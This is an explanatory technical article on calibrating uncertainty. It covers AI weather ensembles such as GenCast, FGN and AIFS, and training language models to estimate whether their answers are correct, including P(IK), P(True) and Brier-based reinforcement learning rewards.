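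With very few members, however, the formula gives too little credit for spread, because the double sum includes each member's distance from itself, which is always zero. With two members, two of the four terms are zero, so the credit is on average half what it would be in a very large ensemble. A network trained on that score would learn to make its forecasts too similar. The "fair" CRPS corrects this by dividing by 2M(M − 1) instead of 2M². In the example, this raises the credit to 28/12 = 2.33 and lowers the score to 1.00.

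But if every member except one exactly matches the observation, the remaining member can take any value without raising the fair score. With two members, if one is right and the other is 10 degrees off, the average distance from the observation is 5 and the credit for spread is also 5, so they cancel. Exact matches would be rare at high numerical precision, but developers train at lower precision to save computing power. Lang and colleagues therefore mixed 95% of the fair score with 5% of the ordinary one and called the result "almost fair".

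Training for FGN and AIFS-CRPS applies the score to each location and variable separately, which doesn't guarantee the right spread for a whole region. Suppose ten wind farms each have an uncertainty of 10 megawatts. If their errors are independent, the uncertainty of the total is about 32 megawatts. If the same weather system affects all ten, the uncertainty of the total can be 100 megawatts. An ensemble could therefore have perfect spread at every farm and still understate the uncertainty of the total by a factor of about three.

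FGN nevertheless does well on regional averages, where its CRPS was on average 8.7% better than GenCast's. Alet and colleagues suggest, without claiming to have proved it, that this is because one set of 32 random numbers has to produce all the variation in a global forecast of 87 million values, so the network can't easily vary neighbouring places independently.

### Spread-skill ratio, rank histogram and coverage

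A good CRPS doesn't establish calibration, since a model can also earn it with more accurate forecasts. Meteorologists have separate checks for spread.

The spread-skill ratio compares the size of the spread with the size of the error. If the truth behaves like one more member of the ensemble, it should lie about as far from the centre as the members do. The ratio is

√(average variance of the members / mean squared error of the ensemble mean)

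and it should be 1. Below 1, the ensemble is overconfident, and above 1 it is underconfident. The average of M members also has a little chance error, so evaluators often subtract the average variance divided by M from the squared error first.

A rank histogram shows how often the observed value falls in each position among the sorted members over many forecasts. M sorted members divide the scale into M + 1 slots. With members at 14, 16 and 21 °C, an observation of 19 °C falls in the third slot of four. If the truth behaves like another member, it lands in every slot equally often and the histogram is flat. An ensemble with too little spread gives a U shape, because the truth often falls above or below all or nearly all of the members. Too much spread gives a hump in the middle.

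Coverage tests a stated range directly by counting how often the range contains the true value. An ensemble's 90% range runs from its 5th to its 95th percentile.

A model can have a perfect spread-skill ratio but poor coverage, because the ratio averages spread and error over many places before comparing them. Here are two invented regions with the same number of forecasts and normally distributed errors.

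| | Spread of the members | Actual error | Coverage of the 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region A | 1 °C | 2 °C | 59% |
| Region B | 2 °C | 1 °C | 99.9% |
| Both together | ratio = √(2.5/2.5) = 1 | | 79% |

The average variance and the average squared error are both (1² + 2²)/2 = 2.5. The global ratio therefore suggests perfect calibration, but the 90% ranges contain the truth only 79% of the time overall and barely more than half the time in region A.

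The CRPS isn't very sensitive to this problem either. In region A, doubling the members' spread to match the actual error would raise coverage from 59% to 90%, but the expected CRPS would improve only from 1.22 to 1.13. A developer who watched only the CRPS could easily miss ranges half as wide as they should be.

### Calibration compared with ECMWF's ensemble

Price and colleagues compared GenCast with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on weather from 2019. GenCast's spread-skill ratios were usually close to 1 and its rank histograms tended to be flat, and by these two measures it was generally calibrated as well as the physics-based ensemble or better. It also had a significantly better CRPS on 97.4% of 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and time ahead. (The version that later appeared in *Nature* has 97.2%, according to The Decoder.)

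Price and colleagues point out that this kind of test treats a single reconstruction of the weather as the truth, although the reconstruction has errors too. For a forecast only a few hours ahead, an ensemble could score best by starting every member from that reconstruction and ignoring its uncertainty. The test therefore favours too little spread at short range.

FGN improved slightly on GenCast's calibration. Alet and colleagues compared the two on weather from 2023, using a version of GenCast that DeepMind had adapted for daily operation. For the five variables they plotted, FGN's spread-skill ratio stayed close to 1 for all 15 days, while GenCast's was a little worse over the first five to seven days. They compared FGN with ECMWF's ensemble on the CRPS, and FGN's score was better by more than 10% on average. As region A illustrates, a better CRPS is weak evidence about spread, so this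 result doesn't show whether FGN is better calibrated than ECMWF's ensemble.

AIFS-CRPS, for example, had better CRPS but worse calibration than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. From February to September 2024, its scores were 5% to 20% better for most variables above the surface. But it tended to have too much spread outside the tropics. Its spread also matched its error less well than the physics-based ensemble's did for the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hPa, a standard indicator of large-scale weather patterns.

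Lang and colleagues think the starting states are the likely cause of the excess spread. ECMWF perturbs these states to make the spread of its physics-based ensemble more reliable, but AIFS-CRPS makes smaller errors, so it probably needs smaller perturbations. Errors in the starting state may also be partly counted twice. All the members started from one state in training, so the learned randomness had to account for errors in that state. In use, the members start from different states as well. First tests with revised perturbations improved the match between spread and error.

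In 46-day forecasts with eight members each, Lang and colleagues found a remarkably good match between spread and error for the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a slow pattern of tropical wind and rain that forecasters follow for weeks. The model's training had never gone beyond 72 hours. However, a good match on one large-scale index doesn't show that the spread is reliable for other weather. Rainfall forecasts from the higher-resolution version became less skilful than ECMWF's after about eight days, probably because the members were too similar.

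### Coverage from 2022 to 2024

Asch, Rossellini and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction*, reached a less favourable conclusion by measuring coverage at each point on the map. They tested forecasts of temperature near the ground and 12-hour rainfall for 2022 to 2024. The models were the operational GenCast, AIFS-ENS (a version of AIFS-CRPS) and Google's NeuralGCM, a hybrid that calculates large-scale air flow with physics and learns the rest.

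Five days ahead, the ranges were usually too narrow, both at the 90% target and at most other target levels. Exceptions included NeuralGCM's rainfall ranges, which were too wide at targets below 90%. The errors also varied by region. The correction Asch and colleagues applied afterwards made a large difference to GenCast's temperature ranges in the Andes and India, AIFS-ENS's temperature ranges in central Africa, and NeuralGCM's rainfall ranges in the Sahara. Coverage of the temperature ranges was better over the ocean than over land for GenCast, better over land for NeuralGCM, and similar over both for AIFS-ENS.

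Some of the disagreement with the earlier results comes from using different measures, since a ratio averaged over the globe can hide regional errors. The studies also evaluated different quantities. Price and colleagues left rainfall out of their main results because they doubted the quality of the ERA5 rainfall data, and most of their 1,320 targets were above the surface.

The number of members also affects how often an ensemble's range contains the truth. Asch and colleagues estimated percentiles by interpolating between members. Suppose the truth behaves exactly like one more member, as it would in a perfect ensemble. Under the interpolation rule that most software uses by default, the 90% range would still contain the truth only about 83% of the time with 25 members and 87% with 51, because small ensembles rarely reach far enough into the tails. AIFS-ENS had 25 members, NeuralGCM 51,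 and GenCast 52 or 56, so ensemble size may explain some of the shortfall, especially for AIFS-ENS. Asch and colleagues accept that more members may help, but argue that even an unlimited number would leave errors in the model itself.

Asch and colleagues checked the forecasts against ERA5, which may have put two of the models at a disadvantage. DeepMind and ECMWF had adapted GenCast and AIFS-ENS to ECMWF's operational estimates of the weather. These estimates can differ from ERA5, particularly for temperatures near the ground in mountains, and any such difference would count as a forecast error. AIFS-ENS also had an advantage, because its training included weather from 2021 to 2023, most of the test period, but its ranges were still too narrow.

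These objections make the size of the shortfall uncertain, but the finding that coverage varies greatly from place to place still holds. That variation is what matters to a user in any one place.

### Correcting the ranges as outcomes arrive

Asch and colleagues corrected the ranges with online conformal prediction, a method that widens or narrows each new range according to how often earlier ones contained the truth. For a 90% range, it works as follows:

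1. Take the ensemble's 5th and 95th percentiles, and move each outwards by an amount c, the padding. A negative c moves them inwards.
2. Wait until the forecast day has passed, and check whether the truth fell inside the padded range.
3. If it fell outside, increase c by 0.9η, where η is a fixed step size.
4. If it fell inside, decrease c by 0.1η.
5. Use the new c for the next forecast.

The padding applies at both ends, so the full width changes by twice these amounts. Here are four invented one-day forecasts with η = 0.5 °C.

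| Day | Ensemble's range | Padding | Padded range | Observed | Result | Next padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 to 18 °C | 0 | 12 to 18 °C | 19.0 °C | miss | 0.45 |
| 2 | 13 to 19 °C | 0.45 | 12.55 to 19.45 °C | 17.0 °C | hit | 0.40 |
| 3 | 11 to 16 °C | 0.40 | 10.6 to 16.4 °C | 16.2 °C | hit | 0.35 |
| 4 | 10 to 15 °C | 0.35 | 9.65 to 15.35 °C | 15.9 °C | miss | 0.80 |

On day 3, the padding turned a miss into a hit. One miss cancels nine hits, so the padding stays level in the long run only if one forecast in ten misses. Adding up all the changes over T forecasts gives

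share of misses = 0.1 + (final padding − initial padding) / (ηT)

The padding stays within limits. It shrinks once the range includes every temperature that could occur, because every forecast is then a hit, and it grows once the range is empty, because an empty range always misses. The last term therefore goes to zero as T grows, and the share of misses approaches 10%.

This argument doesn't depend on the weather or on the quality of the ensemble. A poor ensemble would end up with good coverage but very wide ranges. The argument resembles Foster and Vohra's result that a forecaster can become calibrated through feedback alone.

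The guarantee alone is also weak over short periods. For five-day forecasts, Asch and colleagues prove that after T forecasts the share of misses differs from the target by at most (b + 5η)/(ηT), where b is the span of possible values. With a span of 60 °C and η = 0.5 °C, the bound still allows a difference of 12.5 percentage points after a thousand forecasts. In practice, coverage came within one percentage point of the target in days and within a tenth of a point in about a month.

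In their tests, Asch and colleagues adjusted the target level of the range rather than the number of degrees, then calculated the padding from the previous year's errors at the same place. This allows the same step size to work in both a desert and a rainforest. The corrected ranges matched their targets almost exactly for forecasts from one to fifteen days ahead. An older method, which fits a standard probability curve to the ensemble using the last 30 days of outcomes, also helped but was less accurate. Asch and colleagues acknowledge that weather services have more specialised methods, which might have done better than this older one.

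The CRPS hardly changed, so the better coverage didn't come from making the ranges needlessly wide. But the method corrects each place, variable and lead time separately, which turns a set of possible weather maps into separate ranges. An electricity company couldn't add up the corrected ranges for ten wind farms to get a range for the total. The method also doesn't move the centre of each range. If an ensemble is always two degrees too cold, the correction widens the range in both directions, when shifting it up would be better.

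### Extreme weather

Asch and colleagues also looked separately at days when the observed temperature or rainfall was above the 95th percentile for that place and date. In every case, the ensembles' original coverage was worse on these days than overall. The researchers conclude that the models don't correctly represent the likelihood of extremes.

The comparison can't establish that by itself, because it selects days by their outcome. If a forecaster ignores the current weather and always gives the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the local climate, that range will contain the truth 90% of the time, as it should, but never on days above the 95th percentile. A better forecaster, whose calibrated forecasts explained half of the day-to-day variance, would still cover only about 60% of those days, assuming normal distributions. Nobody could have picked out those days in advance.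 A fairer test would select the days on which the ensemble gave a high chance of an extreme and count how often one occurred.

Brier scores for extreme events avoid the problem because they include every forecast, whether or not the extreme arrived. GenCast scored significantly better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble at forecasting temperatures and winds above the 99th percentile, and it kept that advantage up to the 99.99th. Price and colleagues also calculated how much the forecasts would be worth to someone deciding whether to prepare for a 99.99th-percentile heatwave one day ahead, when preparing costs a twentieth of the loss from being unprepared. GenCast's forecasts were worth 1.9 times as much as those from ECMWF's ensemble. These results show that GenCast gives better warnings than its main competitor, but not that its probabilities are calibrated, because a model can lead on both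 measures even if its ranges are too narrow.

Whatever its cause, the poor coverage on extreme days matters to users, because someone who relies on a 90% range to protect crops or patients needs it most on those days. The conformal guarantee doesn't apply to extreme days separately, because it counts all misses together. If 50 of 1,000 days are extreme, the range could miss on all 50 and still achieve 90% coverage overall, as long as it missed on no more than 50 of the other days.

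| | Days | Misses | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme days | 50 | 40 | 20% |
| Other days | 950 | 60 | 93.7% |
| All days | 1,000 | 100 | 90% |

The overall share of misses is exactly 10%, so the padding doesn't tend to grow. A separate correction for extreme days wouldn't solve this, since nobody knows for certain which correction to use until the day is over. In the tests, the correction improved average coverage on extremes for every model, but coverage for temperature remained below the target and the gain for rainfall was marginal. Asch and colleagues suggest that separate padding for the top and bottom of the range would help, because a heatwave needs more room only at the top.

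Weather unlike any in the training data is harder still. Asch and colleagues cite studies of tropical cyclones, the 2024 rainfall in Dubai and record-breaking extremes as evidence that AI models perform poorly on such events. The error can be in the forecast, the spread, or both. Suppose a town's record is 40 °C and the temperature reaches 43 °C. Two ensembles have an average of 36 °C, which is 7 degrees too low, but one has a spread of 1 °C and the other a spread of 4 °C. If their members are normally distributed, the narrow ensemble gives practically no chance of 43 °C or more, while the wide one gives about 4%, which could be a reasonable estimate for such a rare event.

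A single record can't show which of the two ensembles is better calibrated. That takes many forecasts that gave a record about a 4% chance, and a count of how often a record followed. Past events of this kind are few, and the climate that produced them is changing. An ensemble of 50 members can also express probabilities only in steps of 2%. Learned models can produce thousands of members with little compute, which makes the steps finer. But if a network's training has left it unable to predict 43 °C, none of the extra members will reach that temperature, and the spread still won't reveal the problem.

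## How a language model is trained to estimate whether it knows an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, picking each at random according to the probabilities it has calculated. If it answers the same question 30 times, it may therefore give several different answers, and the share that are right measures how reliably it answers that question. Calculating this share requires an answer key, which users don't have. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to estimate the share from the question alone. They called this estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer.

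### Training P(IK)

Most of the work used TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions with short answers. The procedure was as follows:

1. Put ten other trivia questions and their answers in front of the question, so that the model replies in the right format.
2. Sample 30 answers at temperature 1, the setting at which the model picks tokens with exactly the probabilities it has calculated.
3. Mark each answer right or wrong by comparing its text with the answer key.
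4. Turn the question into 30 training examples, one for each answer, labelled "I know" if that answer was right and "I don't know" if it was wrong.
5. Add a confidence head that reads the model's activations at the last token of the question.
6. Adjust the head and all the model's other weights to minimise cross-entropy on these labels.

Suppose 12 of the 30 answers are right. The training set then contains the question 12 times with the label "I know" and 18 times with "I don't know". If the head reports r, its average loss on these examples is

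−0.4 ln r − 0.6 ln(1 − r)

The loss is again lowest when the estimate equals the share of right answers, here 0.4, so the 30 yes-or-no labels have the same effect as a single label of 0.4.

That label is only an estimate. If the model's true success rate on the question is 40%, the share of right answers among 30 samples has a standard error of about 9 points, so the model could easily get 9 or 15 right instead of the expected 12. Kadavath and colleagues found they needed unusually large training batches, of 7,680 examples, because of this noise.

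They studied models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. They also trained a version on four tasks together: trivia, arithmetic, writing Python functions, and LAMBADA, in which the model fills in a missing word in a passage. In early experiments, they tried having the model write its confidence as a percentage instead of using the head, but saw no major gains.

### P(True) judges an answer that already exists

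To get P(True), researchers first sample an answer from the model, then show the model the question with this answer and ask whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "(A)". This needs no added head or further training, because large models were already well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options.

In the example with 12 right answers out of 30, a perfect P(True) would be 1 for each of the 12 right answers and 0 for each of the 18 wrong ones. A perfect P(IK) would be 0.4, the average of those 30 values. P(True) can therefore be more informative, but it can only be computed once there is an answer. P(IK) is available before the model answers, because the head's only input is the question. A system could use it to decide whether to search for a source or pass the question to a person.

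The two estimates also have different subjects. Kadavath and colleagues describe P(True) as addressing a question about the world, since the prompt doesn't identify the answer as the model's own and would also work for a person's answer. P(IK) is about the model, because another model might answer the same question correctly at a different rate.

### Results on the tasks used for training

The 52-billion-parameter model trained on all four tasks had these results on new questions of the same kinds:

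| Task | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.881 | 0.109 |

Training on trivia alone gave nearly the same result on trivia. The AUROC was 0.864 and the Brier score was 0.151. Kadavath and colleagues describe the larger models' P(IK) as very well calibrated on trivia, and the smallest models had higher calibration error.

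In the table, a question counts as known if more than half of its sampled answers were right, so the question with 12 right answers out of 30 counts as unknown. For that question, a report of 0.4 matches the training label exactly but receives a Brier penalty of 0.16, while a report of 0 receives none. The Brier scores therefore penalise some estimates that match what the model was trained to report.

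P(True) depended heavily on the prompt. With a fixed prompt containing six mixed examples, it separated right answers from wrong ones but was poorly calibrated, and almost all the arithmetic answers received more than 50%. Including 20 examples from the task itself made the estimates reasonably well calibrated but had less effect on AUROC. Showing the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them also helped, mainly on tasks with short answers.

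The largest model's answers with a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers in general, and this gap grew with model size. Comparing Brier scores across sizes is less informative. The smallest models got almost every coding problem wrong, so they could score well by giving every answer a P(True) near zero. Larger models had the harder task of sorting a mixture of right and wrong programs.

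### What the label counts as knowing

In P(IK), "know" means "answer correctly when sampled". Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with an example of how this definition can mislead. If the task is to name a composite number between 1 and 100, a model that picks whole numbers at random will be right about three quarters of the time, so P(IK) should be about 0.75 even if the model doesn't understand what a composite number is. A model that has memorised the result of 7,781 minus 5,071 also gets the same label as one that calculates it.

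The label also depends on how the model picks its answers. Suppose two questions have one-word answers, and 12 of the model's 30 answers to each are right. The 18 wrong answers are all different on the first question and all the same on the second. If the developers set the model to give its most probable answer every time, it will probably always be right on the first question and always wrong on the second. P(IK) should be 0.4 for both, because it describes answers sampled at temperature 1.

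Marking errors also affect what the head learns. When the answer key is wrong, a model that gives the true answer all 30 times gets a label of 0, and one that repeats the key's mistake all 30 times gets a label of 1. A few random errors matter little because the head learns from many questions, but systematic errors are worse. If a key lists only one spelling of each foreign name, a head can learn to report low confidence on questions about foreign names, and it will appear well calibrated on a test that uses the same kind of key. For code, an answer counted as right if it passed the available tests, which can miss bugs. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't distinguish the truth from what humans say.

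### Source documents and hints

A head could do fairly well by learning which topics the model is good at. To test whether P(IK) reflected more than that, Kadavath and colleagues trained the head on questions alone, then added useful text to the prompt at test time.

For a trivia question about which state established a rodeo hall of fame in 2013, P(IK), the model's estimated probability that it knows the answer, was 18%. Putting a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question raised P(IK) to 78%, although the topic was the same. Across TriviaQA, adding the relevant article raised the average P(IK), and short articles raised it more than long ones, presumably because the answer is easier to find in them.

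They also gave the model hints for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that they had not used to train the head. The hints were worked solutions cut off at various points, and P(IK) generally rose as the model saw more of the solution. Wrong hints, taken from the model's own failed attempts at the same problem, led to a lower P(IK) but still partly misled the head. Hints for a different problem made P(IK) fall.

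The irrelevant hints rule out the possibility that any extra text raises P(IK). The wrong hints are evidence that the head responds to more than the words shared between the hint and the question. A failed attempt at a problem normally mentions the same people and quantities as a successful one, yet it led to lower confidence. The head was therefore using some information about whether the added text would help. These comparisons establish the direction of the change but not its size. Checking whether 78% was calibrated would require counting how often the model answers such questions correctly with the article in the prompt.

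### Confidence from the layers of the network

More recent methods change the confidence estimate's inputs, the source of its labels, or the part of the system that is trained. *MICE for CATs* (Subramani, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) estimates whether a language model has written a correct tool call, a command for another program to carry out. A wrong command can delete a user's files, so the estimate must be made before the program runs it. Like P(True), the estimate is about one particular output.

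A language model processes text through a series of layers, 28 or 32 in the three Llama models tested. The MICE method converts the activations at each layer into words, as though that layer were the last. The text from early layers appears random, and later layers come closer to the final command. A separate program scores how similar each layer's text is to the final command. A small classifier then uses these scores and the probability that the model gave to the command to estimate the chance that the command is correct. The researchers trained the classifier on 1,500 commands covering 50 tools and left the language model unchanged.

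The model's own probabilities were badly calibrated, with errors of 0.18 to 0.31 on a version of ECE that doesn't use bins. The best version of MICE, a random forest, reduced these errors to between 0.03 and 0.04. But replacing each probability with the share of correct commands in its bin did about as well, with errors of 0.04 to 0.05, so the layers weren't needed for calibration.

MICE's confidence estimates were more useful than the binned probabilities for deciding which commands to run. Suppose a correct command scores 1, a wrong one scores −9, and doing nothing scores 0. At 80% confidence, running the command has an expected score of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so the system should run only commands with more than 90% confidence. If a wrong command scores −1 instead, the threshold is 50%. Averaged over all thresholds, the binned probabilities gave scores of 0.110, 0.060 and 0.057 per command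 for the three models, while MICE gave 0.144, 0.104 and 0.095. MICE scored higher because it better distinguished correct commands from wrong ones, while its calibration was similar.

Subramani and colleagues expected a command that takes shape gradually to be more trustworthy than one that changes abruptly in the last few layers. The classifiers' learned weights showed no clear pattern of this kind, and the model's own probability remained the most important input. A command was labeled correct only if it exactly matched a reference that GPT-3.5 had helped produce, so an equally good command written differently was labeled wrong.

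### Training with few correctness labels

Training a model to estimate P(IK) requires questions with known answers, and collecting enough of them for many subjects is expensive. In *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) replaced most of the correctness labels with a measure of how consistently a model answers.

EliCal has two training stages. In the first, the model gives its most probable answer to each question and then 20 sampled answers. The label is the share of samples that agree in meaning with the first answer, so this stage requires no answer key. In the second stage, the label is the share of the 20 samples that are correct, as in P(IK), but this stage uses only 1,000 questions. If a model's most probable answer is wrong, 16 of the 20 samples agree with it, and 2 others are right, the label is 0.8 in the first stage and 0.1 in the second.

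In both stages, a head reads the last token of the question and is trained to minimise squared error, as in the Brier score. Ni and colleagues froze the model's original weights and trained only the head and a small set of added weights, which preserved the model's ability to answer questions.

The training data came from five question sets with about 568,000 questions in total. The results below are for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, and are averages on test questions from the same five sets.

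| Training labels | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement only | 0.712 | 0.13 |
| Correctness, 1,000 questions | 0.734 | 0.15 |
| Agreement, then correctness on 1,000 questions | 0.844 | 0.05 |
| Correctness, all questions | 0.862 | – |

Ni and colleagues describe the two-stage result as about 98% of the best achievable performance. Random confidence values would score 0.5, so it is more informative to compare gains above 0.5. By that measure, the two-stage method achieved about 95% of the best achievable gain. Its advantage over using 1,000 correctness labels alone was smaller for Llama3-8B-Instruct, at 0.795 compared with 0.749.

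The importance of each stage depended on the questions. On TriviaQA, agreement labels alone gave an AUROC of 0.862, and adding correctness labels raised it only to 0.875. On 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions require combining several facts, agreement labels alone gave 0.544, barely better than chance, and adding 1,000 correctness labels raised this to 0.821. Agreement labels can't expose a mistake that the model makes every time, so training still needs some correctness labels.

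Labels were also needed for somewhat more than 1,000 questions, because Ni and colleagues used the test questions from these five sets to choose which saved version of each trained network to evaluate. This probably makes all the trained methods look slightly better than they are. Another language model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, marked the answers against the key, so its mistakes became part of the labels.

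### Rewarding stated confidence

A third approach again has the model write its confidence as a number. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train many models to reason. The model attempts a problem, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence the model states.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a Brier penalty to this reward. Their model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty, and a confidence q. With y equal to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, the reward is

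R = y − (q − y)²

If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when the model states a confidence of q = p, where the reward equals p − p(1 − p) = p². Because p² grows with p, the model maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating the true probability that it is right.

The combination must be chosen carefully because the model controls both its answer and its confidence. The next table gives the expected reward under three schemes, assuming the model always states the true probability. The third scheme adds the logarithmic score to the reward for a right answer.

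| Chance that the answer is right | Correctness and Brier | Brier alone | Correctness and logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.21 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.19 |
| 70% | 0.49 | −0.21 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.81 | −0.09 | 0.57 |

If the model's best answer has a 50% chance of being right, the second and third schemes both give a higher reward for an answer that is certainly wrong, given with 0% confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) derived a simple test for this problem in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. A proper reward scheme passes if, as stated confidence approaches zero, a right answer still gets at least as much reward as a wrong one. The reward of Damani and colleagues just passes, because both get 0. If the Brier penalty counted double, the scheme would fail, because a right answer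 would get −1 and a wrong one 0. The logarithmic score also fails, because its penalty for a right answer grows without limit as confidence approaches zero.

Scoring schemes that give the best expected score for stating the exact probability can still differ in which errors they punish more. Tan and colleagues constructed some that penalise overconfidence more than underconfidence of the same size, and others that do the reverse. The difference doesn't affect a model that can state the exact probability, but in their experiments real models tended to state lower confidence under the first kind and higher confidence under the second.

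*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same formula differently. It starts from a model that answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. Averaging the reward over all thresholds from 0 to 1, with equal weight, gives 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. A single stated confidence thus determines whether the model would risk an answer at each threshold.

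Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often lack the information it needed. In a separate experiment, they trained on 15,000 maths problems. For comparison, they trained one model with the ordinary reward, then trained a second model of the same size, by cross-entropy, to judge the first one's answers.

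| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| HotpotQA: correctness reward and second model | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| HotpotQA: correctness and Brier reward | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Maths: correctness reward | 72.9% | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Maths: correctness reward and second model | 72.9% | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
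| Maths: correctness and Brier reward | 72.7% | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.17 |

The scores in the first row are those a model would get by stating 100% confidence in every answer. Adding the Brier term corrected this overconfidence with little loss of accuracy. The gain over the second model was small on HotpotQA, and on maths the second model was better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The new reward's clearer advantage is that one model both answers the question and estimates its confidence. Briefly training that model first on 500 written examples of uncertainty analysis raised its maths AUROC to 0.78 as well, with an ECE of 0.08.

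The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis did. On HotpotQA, removing the analysis at test time raised the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.03 to 0.09. Prompting the ordinary model to write such an analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

Researchers have since varied the design. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues that the weight changes that improve accuracy conflict with those that improve calibration, and trains for the two separately. The small loss of accuracy in the table suggests that any such conflict was mild in those results. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the Brier reward but also has the model state its confidence in its reasoning. *ConfTuner* (2025) fine-tunes the model directly on a version of the Brier score instead of using reinforcement learning. This score is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the confidence value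 nearest its true chance of being right.

Like P(IK), all these rewards depend on how answers are marked. Damani and colleagues counted a HotpotQA answer as right only if its text exactly matched the key. The model is therefore rewarded for stating low confidence in a true answer if its wording is likely to differ from the key's.

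## How language-model confidence estimates fare on new tasks, across models and after further training

People will ask a deployed language model questions unlike those used to train its confidence head, and developers may keep training the model after fitting the head. Either change can make previously calibrated estimates miscalibrated.

### From trivia to arithmetic, code and word problems

The table compares two versions of the P(IK) head that Kadavath and colleagues trained for their largest model, one trained only on trivia and the other on all four of their training tasks. Neither version was trained on the GSM8K maths problems.

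| Test task | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier score, trivia only | Brier score, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

On arithmetic, the trivia-only head ranked the problems almost as well as the head trained on arithmetic, but its Brier score was more than four times as high, so most of that difference must come from calibration. The trivia-only head was mostly underconfident on new tasks.

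Ranking transferred less well to the other tasks. On LAMBADA, the missing-word task, the head gave low estimates to almost everything, and its Brier score of 0.431 was much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by reporting 50% every time. Larger models had better ranking and calibration on new tasks.

On GSM8K, the head trained on four tasks was better calibrated than the trivia-only head, but it was overconfident, whereas the trivia-only head was underconfident. The Brier scores for GSM8K are not very informative because the model got most of the problems wrong.

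Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, found a clearer difference between how well ranking and calibration carried over to a new task. They trained Qwen3-8B to estimate whether answers from eight models were correct, using MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects. On TriviaQA, its AUROC was about the same as that of an estimator trained on TriviaQA (0.896 and 0.895), but its expected calibration error was higher (0.105 and 0.023). They then reduced the error to 0.031 by fitting a curve from stated confidence to observed frequency on 5% of the TriviaQA data, roughly 700 marked answers.

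This repair takes little effort, but someone has to notice that the task has changed and grade some answers from the new task. It also can't help much in a case like LAMBADA, where the confidence estimates are poor at ranking correct answers above wrong ones.

Calibration can also worsen less than ranking. Subramani and colleagues tested MICE, their confidence estimator for tool calls, on tools it hadn't been trained on. The random-forest version's calibration error rose only slightly, to between 0.05 and 0.07, but its scores for deciding which commands to run fell by 30% to 48%, to 0.096, 0.073 and 0.049 for the three models. For two of them, binning the model's own probabilities scored better. The unseen tools came from the same dataset as the others, so the models were probably right about as often on them, which would keep the estimates close to calibrated on average.

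### Why studies of transfer disagree

Researchers often use a linear probe, which is simpler than a full confidence head. It leaves the language model unchanged and computes a weighted sum of its activations. In *No Answer Needed*, Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) built theirs by averaging a model's activations separately over trivia questions it got right and those it got wrong. The difference between the two averages defines a direction, and a new question's score is the position of its activations along that direction. The score isn't a probability, so their tests measure only how well it ranks questions by how likely the model is to answer them correctly.

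Across six open models, the trivia direction gave these AUROCs on other questions:

| Questions | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Which country a city is in | 0.73 to 0.88 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78 to 0.86 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68 to 0.83 |
| Which country won an Olympic event | 0.59 to 0.77 |
| GSM8K | 0.50 to 0.60 |

In 33 of 36 comparisons, the probe also ranked questions better than the models' verbal confidence did. On GSM8K, however, even the largest model's probe was at chance. This is consistent with the result from Kadavath and colleagues, whose head trained only on trivia scored just 0.624 there.

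*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports much worse transfer for probes trained on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On three other datasets, their AUROCs ranged from 0.39 to 0.66. New probes trained on each of those datasets worked there, so the activations contained information about correctness, but along a different direction from the one the TruthfulQA probes used.

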